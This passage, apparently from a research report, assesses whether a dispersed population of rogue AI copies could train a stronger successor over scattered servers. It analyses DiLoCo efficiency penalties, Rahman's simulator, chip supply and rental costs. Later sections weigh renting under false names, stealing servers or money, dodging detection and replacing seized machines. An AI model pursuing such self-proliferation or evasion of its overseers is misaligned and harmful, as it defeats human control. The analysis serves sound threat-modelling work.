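0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, says in a press release that it trained a 107-billion-parameter model with China Mobile in July 2025 over 1 Gbps links, eight months before the publicity about Covenant-72B. It cites a 357-fold gain in communication efficiency, which measures traffic and speed, not model quality. The company also says it is retraining the model in public and will publish the weights and benchmark results when it finishes. A compute-optimal run at this size would need about 2.1 trillion tokens and 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the compute of Covenant-72B. Until outsiders can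 test the model, the claim is weak evidence that anyone has completed such a run over the internet.

### Distance from the frontier

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI estimated that INTELLECT-1 would score about 98, similar to Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model from around the same time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026. Covenant-72B would surely score higher than INTELLECT-1, but it most closely matches Llama-2-70B, a model from 2023.

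The compute gap is just as wide. Covenant-72B took about a seventh of the compute of DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI estimated that frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4 used about 1,000 times more compute than the largest internet runs of 2025, which were broadly similar in size to Covenant-72B.

Epoch AI also estimated the effective speed of Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. The run's published settings suggest that this estimate is too high. With an average of 16.9 participants, each round processed about 200 million tokens in 21 minutes. That is 7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, more than 4,000 times slower than the data centre. The whole run would take about 80 days at that speed, compared with six days at Epoch AI's figure.

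### Training without willing contributors

The public runs depended on people who chose to supply working servers, install the software and keep their machines online, either for rewards or because they supported the project. A dispersed AI population would have to rent machines, steal them or persuade people to lend them.

Rented chips could fairly easily replace the contributors to a run the size of Covenant-72B, which averaged 24 active participants with eight B200s each, or about 195 chips, for 80 days. But a customer able to rent that many chips could often get them in one data centre and avoid the slow links. Scattering the work becomes useful when the population needs more chips than any one provider will rent to it, and the public runs provide much less evidence about that case. None merged more than 20 full replicas at a time, while a run with 1,000 times the compute of Covenant-72B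 would need about 17,000 eight-B200 servers to finish in 80 days.

The runs also relied on central services. INTELLECT-1 used a shared private network and a master list of active nodes, Covenant-72B used commercial cloud storage and a validator, and Pluralis-8B used a service called the Authorizer. A population of AI copies could run its own equivalents, but losing one of these services could halt training on every machine until the copies replaced it.

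Covenant-72B is still the best evidence that separately owned servers can train a fairly large model together without ruining its quality. But it is too weak to be an example of a successor. An AI system that could rent servers and manage a training run would already be much stronger than Covenant-72B, so a population of such systems that repeated the run exactly would end up with a worse model than it started with.

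## How much efficiency is lost as sites multiply

The public training runs merged at most 20 full replicas at a time, and at that scale the efficiency loss is modest. For models of around a billion parameters, eight replicas need roughly 1.3 to 1.5 times as much compute as a single cluster to reach the same quality. A strong successor might need hundreds of replicas, and researchers have had to extrapolate to that scale. Their estimates for 625 sites range from 3.5 to 20 times the compute a single well-run cluster would need.

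### Why averaging loses information

If training were a linear process, averaging would lose no efficiency. For plain gradient descent on an error surface shaped like a simple bowl, replicas that train separately for 100 steps and then average their weights end up exactly where they would have by averaging their gradients at every step. Language model training differs from this ideal because its optimizers are nonlinear and its error surfaces are irregular.

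AdamW divides each gradient by its typical recent size, so on the first step only the gradient's sign matters. Suppose three replicas compute gradients of 3, −1 and −1 for the same parameter. A cluster would average them to get ⅓ and take a step of 1. Separate replicas would take steps of 1, −1 and −1, which average to −⅓, so the merged model moves the wrong way. Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* that this kind of error can appear on the first step even if the replicas start identical and train on the same kind of data.

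Belilovsky and colleagues divide the error in any direction into two parts:

expected squared error = (mean mismatch)² + variance of the averaged update

The mean mismatch is the systematic difference between what the replicas produce on average and what a cluster would have produced, so averaging more replicas does not remove it. The variance is random noise. Averaging more replicas reduces this noise, but each replica then works with a smaller share of the batch and has noisier gradients.

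The irregular surface adds to the problem. In Rahman's example, two replicas descend parallel valleys, and their average lands on the hill between them. Horoi and colleagues compare the problem to merging models fine-tuned for different tasks, where one model's changes interfere with another's.

Changing the learning rate cannot fully compensate for the efficiency lost by adding workers. *DistP* (Jovanović, Iacob and colleagues, 2026) examines dividing a fixed amount of training data among more workers. With four times as many workers, each takes a quarter as many steps, so the model does not travel as far during training if the learning rate stays the same. Doubling the rate restores the distance, by the paper's measure, but also doubles the effect of noise in each worker's steps. In a cluster that quadruples its batch instead, the larger batch halves the noise, so doubling the rate restores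 the distance and only returns the effect of noise to its original level.

Replicas can drift apart a good deal without ruining a training run. In Pluralis-8B, Avraham and colleagues found that replicas of the same stage were diverging faster than their shared average was moving, and suggested averaging more often. Failed averaging rounds caused brief jumps in divergence but had no measurable effect on the training loss.

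### The DiLoCo scaling laws

The main study of how the penalty changes with model size is *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), by Charles, Teston and colleagues at Google. They trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, either with data parallelism or with DiLoCo using one, two, four or eight replicas. Each model received about 20 tokens per parameter, and the DiLoCo replicas synchronized every 30 steps. The researchers tuned the learning rates and batch size for every combination, then used the trends to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters.

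The table shows how much higher DiLoCo's loss was than data parallelism's. The last column converts the gap for eight replicas into extra compute.

| Parameters | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas | Compute needed with 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% | 2.2× |
| 180 million | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% | 1.6× |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% | 1.4× |
| 1.3 billion | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% | 1.3× |
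| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% | 1.25× |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not run | |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not run | |

The conversion uses the study's fitted law for data parallelism, in which loss is proportional to N^−0.0953. Compute-optimal training takes compute proportional to N², so at 2.4 billion parameters the multiplier is (2.351 ÷ 2.326)^(2 ÷ 0.0953), or about 1.25. Loss falls so slowly with scale that closing a 1% gap takes about a quarter more compute.

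The penalty shrinks as models grow to 2.4 billion parameters, but with four replicas it then stops shrinking. Calculated from the losses that Charles and colleagues report, it is 0.26% at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.27% at 4 billion and 0.29% at 10 billion. (They give 0.18% for the 4-billion model, which does not match those losses.) They did not tune the two largest models individually, so better settings might have reduced the penalty at those sizes.

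They also fitted a power law, L = A × N^α, to each method's losses. The table compares the losses these laws predict for a 10-billion-parameter model with those the researchers then measured.

| Method | A | α | Loss implied at 10 billion | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 18.129 | −0.0953 | 2.02 | 2.090 |
| DiLoCo, 1 replica | 18.363 | −0.0961 | 2.01 | 2.086 |
| DiLoCo, 2 replicas | 18.768 | −0.0969 | 2.02 | 2.086 |
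| DiLoCo, 4 replicas | 19.762 | −0.0992 | 2.01 | 2.096 |
| DiLoCo, 8 replicas | 21.051 | −0.1018 | 2.02 | not run |

The scaling laws predicted almost no penalty at 10 billion parameters, even with eight replicas. But the measured losses were 3 to 4% higher than predicted, an error more than ten times the gap between four replicas and data parallelism. The laws are good enough for planning a run, but they are weak evidence that large models can be divided among many replicas without a penalty.

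DiLoCo with a single replica beat data parallelism at every model size, although it saves no communication. The infrequent outer step itself seems to improve training. A company could use the same step in its own cluster, so comparing eight replicas with one, rather than with data parallelism, gives a fairer measure of the efficiency lost by scattering compute.

Other parts of the study are encouraging for scattered training. The pattern held when the team trained models on up to 16 times the compute-optimal amount of text, with up to four replicas. Larger models also lost less from synchronizing less often, at intervals of up to 300 steps. Koneputugodage and colleagues found the opposite at longer intervals. Waiting 1,000 steps between synchronizations barely affected a model with 160 million parameters but noticeably harmed models with 600 million and 1.5 billion.

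### Epoch AI's extrapolation to 10,000 nodes

Epoch AI concludes from this study that going from one node to eight is equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of 1.5. It does not show how it calculated this figure, but the method used above gives the same result for a 550-million-parameter model if the baseline is single-replica DiLoCo. Epoch AI then estimates "naively" that 10,000 nodes would need 6 times as much compute as a single cluster.

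That figure follows from assuming that every eightfold increase in nodes costs another factor of 1.5:

penalty = 1.5^(log₈ M) = M^0.195

Since 10,000 is about 8^4.43, the penalty for 10,000 nodes is 1.5^4.43, or 6.0. For 625 nodes it is 3.5. A sixfold penalty would be serious but bearable for anyone with a large supply of cheap chips.

The estimated efficiency loss at 10,000 nodes depends heavily on the model size used for the extrapolation. Going from one replica to eight reduces the 2.4-billion-parameter model's efficiency by a factor of only 1.35, which extrapolates to a factor of about 4 at 10,000 nodes. For the 35-million-parameter model, the factor is 2.3, which extrapolates to almost 40. Charles and colleagues also fitted one law to all their DiLoCo runs, L = 19.226 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116, where M is the number of replicas. This law implies a factor of about 9 at 10,000 nodes.

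The shape of the curve is uncertain too. Charles and colleagues tried four formulas and tested them on held-out results. The most accurate put the number of replicas in the exponent of N, which would make the penalty grow exponentially as replicas are added. Its average error was 0.25%, against 0.44% for the simple power law. The two formulas are hard to tell apart with eight replicas or fewer, but they would give very different predictions with hundreds.

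### Tests with up to 128 replicas

Horoi and colleagues tested far more replicas than Charles and colleagues did, though on small models. At 178 million parameters, ordinary DiLoCo's loss rose by 17% from one replica to 128, while the joint law predicts a rise of less than 6%.

Their 512-million-parameter results show the lost efficiency more directly. With data parallelism, the model reached a loss of 2.633, while a 178-million-parameter model trained with about an eighth of the compute reached 2.881. With DiLoCo and 64 replicas, the larger model reached only 2.863, hardly better than the smaller model trained on a single cluster. The table's compute penalty at 512 million parameters is an estimate interpolated between the two data-parallel models.

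| Replicas | DiLoCo | IsoLoCo | Epoch AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5× | below 1× | 1.5× |
| 16 | 1.9× | 1.0× | 1.7× |
| 32 | 3.2× | 1.5× | 2.0× |
| 64 | 7× | 2.1× | 2.3× |

Epoch AI's rule fits ordinary DiLoCo well up to 16 replicas, but greatly underestimates the lost efficiency beyond that. IsoLoCo, which evens out the merged pseudo-gradient, does much better than ordinary DiLoCo. A single cluster could get some of this advantage too, since IsoLoCo with one replica also beat data parallelism. Compared with one-replica IsoLoCo, using 64 replicas reduces efficiency by a factor of about 3.

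The penalty for a large run is probably smaller than these tests suggest. Horoi and colleagues kept the total batch at about 2 million tokens, so with 64 replicas, each processed only about 32,000 tokens per step. Charles and colleagues found that the best total batch roughly doubles between one replica and eight, and larger models also use larger batches.

Better optimizers may reduce the penalty further. Belilovsky and colleagues tested 8 to 96 replicas and found that adding replicas caused less degradation with optimizers that spread noise evenly across directions. At 96 replicas, the best of these reduced the degradation by up to 6% compared with existing methods. For every inner optimizer they tried, the gap to data parallelism narrowed as models and datasets grew. *MuLoCo* also reports results competitive with data parallelism at 15 billion parameters.

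Averaging gives diminishing returns in other kinds of models too. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (2021) found that adding participants stopped giving proportional gains somewhere between 10 and 50 participants. The limit may not be fixed, however. In *Near-Optimal Decentralized Stochastic Convex Optimization over Networks*, Kluger, Attia and Koren (2026) proved that a better algorithm raises the number of workers that can share a job without losing efficiency. Their proof covers convex problems, where any solution that small changes cannot improve is the best one overall. On a well-connected network, the limit grows with the number of training samples to the power of ¾, rather than with its square root. With 100 million samples, that means about a million workers instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. Language models are not convex, so these numbers do not apply to them,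 but if their limit also rose with the size of the run, larger runs could use more workers without losing efficiency.

The efficiency loss in all these results depends on the number of replicas, which can be much smaller than the number of machines. A thousand machines in 20 well-connected data centres could act as 20 replicas. If they were in a thousand different places, they would have to work as a thousand replicas or form groups that split the model between them.

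### Rahman's efficiency model

Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built a simulator that combines the replica penalty with the other costs of scattered training. It multiplies the raw compute of a run by an efficiency factor, η, made up of four terms:

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

- The synchronization term, η_H, covers the harm from long gaps between outer steps. It equals 1 − α × log₁₀(H), where H is the number of inner steps and α falls as models grow. A 250-billion-parameter model has an α of about 0.05, so 50 inner steps leave an efficiency of 0.91.
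- The compression term, η_comp, is 0.99 when replicas compress their updates 150-fold. Rahman based this on Covenant-72B, after originally assuming only 16-fold compression.
- The replica term, η_rep, covers the loss from averaging and is usually the largest penalty. It ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15.
- The activation term, η_act, applies only if the nodes split a model's layers between them and compress what they pass on. Otherwise it is 1.

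A further adjustment, χ, accounts for node memory limiting model size. Because of this limit, a large scattered run trains a small model on far more text than is optimal. Centralized-equivalent compute is then raw compute × η × χ.

Rahman looked for the cheapest hardware that could match well-known training runs after accounting for the efficiency loss but before adjusting for model size. Each node has a 100 Mbps link and at most the computing power of 16 H100s, and a run may last about two years. The last column, calculated from η and χ, gives the raw compute needed per unit of centralized-equivalent compute.

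| Target | Nodes | Model | η | χ | Centralized-equivalent FLOP | Raw compute per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | 91B | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 160B | 0.60 | 0.96 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | 160B | 0.37 | 0.63 | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | 4.3 |
| GPT-4 | 101 | 160B | 0.26 | 0.37 | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 625 | 250B | 0.15 | 0.32 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 20 |
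| GPT-5 | 2,880 | 180B | 0.42 | 0.29 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 8 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | 180B | 0.39 | 0.21 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 12 |

Rahman concludes that scattered training could produce models as capable as current frontier models. The second-to-last column gives that conclusion less support. The largest configuration is supposed to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but its model would only match one trained on a centralized cluster with a fifth of that compute, about what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. Returns also diminish quickly. Going from 34 nodes to 101 triples the hardware but adds only about 22% to the centralized-equivalent compute.

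The two largest configurations waste less than the 625-node one because pairs of nodes share each replica and synchronize every 3 steps rather than every 19. Faster links also reduce waste by allowing more frequent synchronization. In Rahman's simulator, reaching 10²⁵ FLOP before the model-size adjustment takes 34 nodes with 100 Mbps links but only 16 with 1 Gbps links. With the faster links, replicas synchronize every 2 steps and efficiency rises from 0.37 to 0.82. A population renting servers with fast links would therefore lose less than the main table suggests.

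### The 625-node case

The configuration that matches Llama 3.1 405B has 625 nodes with 50 A100s each.

- The chips perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of raw training compute.
- Multiplying by the efficiency of 0.152 leaves 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.
- Multiplying by the model-size adjustment of 0.321 leaves 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The two factors multiply to 0.049, so the run uses about 20 units of raw compute for every unit of centralized-equivalent compute. The scattered machines have the computing power of nearly 10,000 H100s, but a single cluster of about 480 H100s could train an equally good model in the same time.

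The adjustment is large because 250 billion parameters is far too few for so much compute. By the 120N² formula, 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would suit a model of about 1.4 trillion parameters. Rahman acknowledges that the adjustment is too pessimistic when the overtraining is moderate, because a smaller model takes less compute to run. That saving would matter for a population with a huge number of copies. But this run uses 26 times the optimal amount of text for its model, which is well beyond moderate overtraining.

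The run would also need more than 100 trillion training tokens, compared with 14.8 trillion for DeepSeek-V3. Rahman assumes that enough good text exists and accepts that this is generous. If the run had to repeat its data, the true figure would be higher than 20.

### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI's rule gives a penalty of 3.5 for 625 nodes, while Rahman's efficiency factor alone gives 1 ÷ 0.152, or 6.6. Epoch AI counts only the effect of adding replicas, but Rahman also includes synchronization and compression. By the formulas above, those two add only about 8% to the compute needed, so Rahman's replica penalty is still about 6.1.

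The estimates differ mostly because they rise at different rates as replicas are added. Epoch AI assumes a factor of 1.5 for every eightfold increase in replicas, while Rahman's result implies about 1.8. Both are within the range that Charles and colleagues measured for models of different sizes, but the difference compounds over three eightfold increases. The remaining factor of 3.1 in Rahman's estimate comes from the undersized model, which Epoch AI's rule doesn't account for. A population could avoid much of that loss by using nodes with more memory or by splitting the model between nodes.

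Neither estimate has much data behind it at this scale. Rahman fitted the main efficiency terms to experiments with at most 16 replicas and 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated up to 250-fold in the number of replicas and 10- to 300-fold in model size. Rahman treats Covenant-72B as support for the simulator, and it does support the assumptions about compression. However, it merged an average of only 17 replicas, so it provides almost no evidence about efficiency with 625.

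Rahman assumes that the replica penalty falls with model size because replicas of larger models follow more similar paths. That explanation looks doubtful, because Douillard and colleagues found in their Streaming DiLoCo experiments that the replicas' updates were less alike in larger models. The penalty may still fall with size for another reason, such as larger batches.

Converting loss into compute adds more uncertainty. Rahman uses scaling laws that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and says the resulting error could go in either direction. Splitting models between nodes also adds uncertainty, since the centralized-equivalent compute of a 2,000-node run would fall by about half under pessimistic assumptions about activation compression.

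### An experiment to test the extrapolation

Researchers could settle much of this by simulating the replicas in one data centre, because slow links affect how long a DiLoCo run takes but not the weights it produces. A useful experiment would train models of 1, 4 and 10 billion parameters with 8, 32, 128 and 512 replicas each, keeping the total data fixed for each model size and tuning the batch size and learning rates every time. It should include IsoLoCo and the better inner optimizers as well as ordinary DiLoCo. For comparison, it would need data-parallel runs with several amounts of compute, so that researchers could measure the penalty directly instead of inferring it from a scaling law.

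One compute-optimal training run for a 10-billion-parameter model takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, a fifth of the compute used for INTELLECT-1. Tuning would multiply that figure, and holding 512 replicas takes a lot of memory. Horoi and colleagues ran out of memory at 128 replicas of a 512-million-parameter model. Still, a large AI company could easily afford the experiment.

Epoch AI's rule predicts a penalty of 3.4 for 512 replicas, and the slope implied by Rahman's 625-node result gives about 6. If the measured penalty were well below both predictions for a 10-billion-parameter model and still falling with model size, hundreds of sites could train a large successor fairly efficiently. If the penalty began rising sharply beyond 32 replicas, as it did for ordinary DiLoCo at 512 million parameters, even Rahman's overall factor of 20 could be too optimistic.

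## How much compute a dispersed population could gather and keep

The world has more than enough AI chips for a scattered training run at frontier scale. The much harder problems for a dispersed population would be paying for the chips, keeping them for months and fitting a large enough model onto each machine. Renting 10,000 servers for 100 days would cost roughly $400 million to $900 million at late-2026 prices, and plain DiLoCo would waste nearly all of that compute.

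### Four yardsticks for the supply of chips

In its 2025 review, Epoch AI compared open training networks with three larger pools of computing power: the world's AI chips, the volunteer project Folding@home and Bitcoin mining. The table converts each into H100s, at about 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip. For Bitcoin, it shows how many H100s the same money would buy at about $50,000 each, including the server and networking, a price calculated from Rahman's figures.

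| Yardstick | Epoch AI's figure | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in the world, late 2025 | 15.7 million H100-equivalents | 15.7 million |
| Bitcoin mining equipment | about $30 billion | 600,000 |
| Folding@home at its peak | 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | 2,400 |
| Largest open training network (Covenant AI's) | 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | 2,300 at 40% utilization |

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of those were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. The stock tripled during 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026, which would bring the number running to well over 30 million by October.

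These figures set an upper limit on what anyone could gather. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. Several of them rent chips to outside customers, and a population without legal standing could in principle rent them under a false name. Epoch AI suggested in a 2025 review that a significant share of the world's chips might sit idle for long periods. Rental prices have risen considerably since then, so idle chips are probably scarcer now.

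Folding@home's peak speed was about twice the March 2020 figure in Long's essay and exceeded that of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. If the volunteers had sustained it for 100 days, they could have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the compute used for GPT-4. That peak is now small by the AI industry's standards. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 long-term contract at 87,000, 910C first quoted at 66,000* mentions a single order of about 300 H100 servers passing through a Hong Kong warehouse in September 2026. Those servers have about the same combined rated speed as all of Folding@home at its peak.

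Folding@home shows how much hardware people will lend for a cause they support. A rogue population could not openly ask for such help. Most volunteers also had ordinary home computers, which can run small independent simulations but have too little memory to train a large model.

Bitcoin is a closer match in one way, because its network pays machine owners without needing to know who they are. But it pays them in newly issued coins that other people want to buy. AIs would have to bring in money from elsewhere or persuade people to value a new coin. The blockchain that rewarded Covenant-72B's participants shows that the second approach can work on a small scale. Epoch AI's $30 billion figure is rough, since it multiplies a 2024 estimate of construction costs by the network's total mining rate. The same sum now buys a much smaller share of the industry, because spending on AI chips and data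 centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or about $30 billion every 11 days.

Covenant AI's network is the only one of the four that trains models. Its published settings imply a speed of about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, far below the estimate in the table. Epoch AI concluded that the largest training networks could grow 30-fold, to the size of Folding@home, or up to 3,000-fold, to the size of Bitcoin. Dividing Folding@home's peak by 30 gives 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, so Epoch's forecast also seems to start from a network of about the size that Covenant's settings imply.

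No open run since then appears to have used more computing power. The whole swarm in Pluralis's June 2026 run was equivalent to about 41 H100s. Pluralis counted 330 contributor nodes, although Fair Observer describes the run as using thousands of chips. These networks also rely on willing contributors, whom a rogue population might not have.

### A run on 10,000 servers

Suppose a population somehow obtains 10,000 nodes, each a server with eight H100s, and trains on them for 100 days.

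- The nodes have 80,000 chips between them, with a combined rated speed of 8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.
- At 40% utilization, they perform 3.2 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second.
- In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, that comes to about 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
- Dividing by six, Epoch AI's rough penalty for 10,000 nodes, leaves about 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The result is 14 times the compute of DeepSeek-V3, a fifth more than that of Llama 3.1 405B, and about 70% of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. The assumed utilization is a little optimistic, since INTELLECT-1 reached 36% when its nodes were spread over three continents.

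Eighty thousand H100s were 0.5% of the AI chips running at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was then using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.19 million. The scattered run would need about a twentieth of OpenAI's computing power. That is a small amount for a leading company, but it would make the population a very large customer for any cloud provider.

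### The rental bill

The run uses 80,000 chips × 24 hours a day × 100 days = 192 million chip-hours. The price per hour depends on how long the customer commits to renting.

At the cheap end, Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reports an offer of 14.58 yuan (about $2) per chip-hour. The Russian article *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) cites data showing typical H100 rents rose from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 in August. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October.

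| Terms | Price per chip-hour | Bill for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year lease in China | about $2 | about $400 million |
| Typical rent, August 2026 | just under $3 | about $570 million |
| Nebius, on demand, October 2026 | $4.50 | $864 million |

The first row is unrealistic for a 100-day run because the customer would have to sign a five-year contract for about $7 billion. Buying the hardware would cost around $4 billion at Rahman's prices.

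Renting chips at short notice has also become more expensive. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that rents since January have risen by 35% for H100s and 160% for the newer H200s. Rents for a workstation card, the RTX PRO 6000, rose by about 65%, so owners of smaller machines also forgo more rental income by lending them out. Estimates differ for some chips. Andreessen Horowitz reports a 120% rise for B200s, while the figures in the Russian article imply a rise of less than 20% by August.

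The population might not find enough servers at any of these prices. In September 2026, a customer in China offered 100,000 yuan a month per H100 server for a three-month rental. Shanghai Metals Market reports that this was 18% above the top of the usual range and that no machines were available. Another customer wanted 16 servers for three months. A request for 10,000 servers would be over 600 times larger and would push up the price.

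### Why most of the compute would go to waste

Each server's 640 GB of chip memory limits a plain DiLoCo model to about 45 billion parameters, however many nodes take part.

The full run would provide over 1,100 times the compute needed for compute-optimal training of a model that size. By the 120N² formula, training 45 billion parameters optimally takes about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which nine of the 10,000 nodes could supply in 100 days if they lost no efficiency. Even training on ten times the optimal amount of text would take only about 90 nodes.

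It would also need about 1,000 trillion tokens, nearly 70 times as many as DeepSeek-V3's training used. Rahman thinks developers have not yet been able to collect even tens of trillions of tokens of unique text from the open web. So the population would have to train on the same text many times, and a model learns less from each repetition.

Rahman's figures suggest that the extra training would achieve little. In his simulator, raising the amount of text from 26 to 51 times the optimum lowers the model-size adjustment from 0.32 to 0.21. If the adjustment kept falling at the same rate, it would be about 0.03 for this run. The run's 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would then be equivalent to about 1.5 × 10²⁴, less than half the compute of DeepSeek-V3. A single cluster of about 400 H100s could do as well in the same 100 days. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the cases Rahman modelled and ignores the shortage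 of text, but the loss is so large that a better estimate would hardly change the conclusion.

The limit is even tighter on home machines, for which *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) proposes training each block of the model towards its own local objective, so that no machine has to handle the whole model.

Splitting the model across servers would make the example much more threatening. A compute-optimal model for 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP has about 620 billion parameters, and 14 of these servers could hold and train it together. The 10,000 nodes would then form about 714 groups, each training one replica. With 714 replicas instead of 10,000, the penalty under Epoch AI's rule would fall from 6 to 3.6, leaving about 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If compressing the traffic between the 14 stages reduced that by two-thirds, as Rahman's pessimistic assumption implies, about 2.6 × 10²⁵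 FLOP would remain, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

The value of the 10,000 servers therefore depends mostly on whether a population could get split models to work at this size. The largest model Pluralis lists has 13 billion parameters, about a fiftieth of this size, and its training run was only a test of the system.

### Whether rogue AIs could earn the rent

Segerie's argument for exponential growth started from a rental price of $1 an hour per chip. At $3 an hour per chip, a server with eight H100s costs $24 an hour, or $576 a day, and the AIs running on it must earn at least that much to keep it.

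They would also be bidding against everyone else who wants the server. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 highest price in the Yangtze River Delta rises again* attributes a September 2026 rise in rents mainly to demand for running AI models, and mentions that a leading AI application had cut back free use. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic, one of the biggest customers, agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2.

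Competition would affect the AIs' income as well as their costs. If an AI agent can earn more than the rent on its server, a lawful company can rent another server to run a second agent. Companies have a reason to keep adding agents until lower prices for the service or higher rents remove the extra profit. A rogue AI selling the same service would then earn barely enough to cover its own rent.

It might not earn even that, because its customers could usually rent a stronger model from a leading company. A model's earnings depend on what else is available. GPT-3 might have made its owner rich in 2011, when nothing else came close, but a business built on it today would quickly fail.

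This argument is strongest for ordinary services such as programming or customer support. Rogue AIs would pay no salaries or taxes, and they might earn more from crime, where lawful companies don't compete with them. But other criminals can use AI too, so these profits might also shrink over time.

Training adds a further cost, because a server that is busy training cannot serve customers, so other servers have to pay its rent. If each earning server makes a profit equal to 10% of its rent, the population needs ten of them for every server that trains. The effect on the 10,000-node run is as follows:

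| Profit, as a share of rent | Earning servers needed | H100s in those servers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20,000 | 160,000 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 800,000 |
| 2% | 500,000 | 4 million |

The compute in the middle row is 5% of the AI compute running at the end of 2025, and more than xAI was using at that time. Wijk declined to predict that rogue AIs could get that share. A smaller population could save up instead, but one running 10,000 servers at a 10% profit would have to save for 1,000 days to pay for 100 days of training. During that time, its money could be seized, and other developers would keep improving their models.

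Companies face the same problem and solve it by borrowing or finding investors. In July 2026, Nebius borrowed about $775 million against its chips and its customers' contracts, which is more than the run would cost at typical August rents. A population without legal standing has no property that a lender could claim and no contracts that a court would enforce. It would need people or companies to borrow on its behalf, who would then have a good deal of control over the money.

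### Stealing machines instead of renting them

These objections mostly don't apply to stolen servers. The population pays no rent on a stolen server, so it doesn't matter how much other customers would pay for it or whether the AI running on it could earn enough to support itself. That AI can spend all its time training. If most of a population's machines were stolen, the number it could run would depend on how well it could take and keep them, and hardly at all on the market.

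At $3 per chip-hour, 10,000 stolen servers would cost their owners nearly $5.8 million a day in lost rent. In a tight market, most suitable servers already have paying customers, who would notice if their machines slowed down or stopped. Idle servers have no customers to notice, but training would run them at nearly full power, and the owner could see the increase in electricity use.

AIs could also steal money and rent the servers normally. They would need hundreds of millions of dollars for the example run, and would have to pay cloud providers without the authorities tracing or freezing the money. Ngo and Greenblatt disagreed about how easily the authorities could stop such purchases.

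### Losing machines during the run

Ordinary hardware faults would be a minor problem. Meta recorded 419 hardware failures on 16,384 H100s in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B, which Rahman converts to about one failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the 10,000-node run would have about 38 failures a day. Methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo let the other machines keep training, and a rental company would normally repair or replace a faulty server. A population using stolen machines might have to abandon the faulty ones.

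Owners and providers taking their machines back would be a much bigger problem. Nobody has measured how long a rogue AI could keep a server of this kind, so these figures are only illustrative. If nodes lasted 30 days on average and the population never replaced them, fewer than 400 of the original 10,000 would remain after 100 days, and the run would get only 29% of the planned compute. To stay at full strength, the population would have to find about 330 new servers a day, or 1,000 a day if nodes lasted 10 days on average.

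Adding a replacement node to the run is relatively easy. It would have to download the full training state of the 45-billion-parameter model, up to 640 GB, which takes about an hour and a half at 1 Gbps, a tiny part of a 30-day stay. It is harder to obtain thousands of extra servers while investigators are learning from the ones they have already recovered.

A cloud company that discovers one fraudulent customer can look for similar accounts and close them all the same day. Training software can keep running when some machines drop out, but it cannot replace a supplier that has shut the population out.

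Rahman considers the related case of a developer secretly training a large model in a world that restricts AI. He expects the chance of detection to accumulate over time, which favours short runs, but finishing sooner takes more sites, which make the operation more visible and expensive. A simple calculation suggests that the two effects on detection could roughly cancel out. A run on 10,000 nodes for 100 days and a run on 5,000 nodes for 200 days both take a million node-days. If each node has the same small daily chance of exposing the whole operation, that chance must be below about 0.7 in a million for either run to have better than even odds of finishing.

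The developer in Rahman's scenario owns its chips, so nobody can evict it without first discovering what it is doing. But a rogue population can lose a server over an unpaid bill or a routine security check, even if nobody suspects that the server was training a model.

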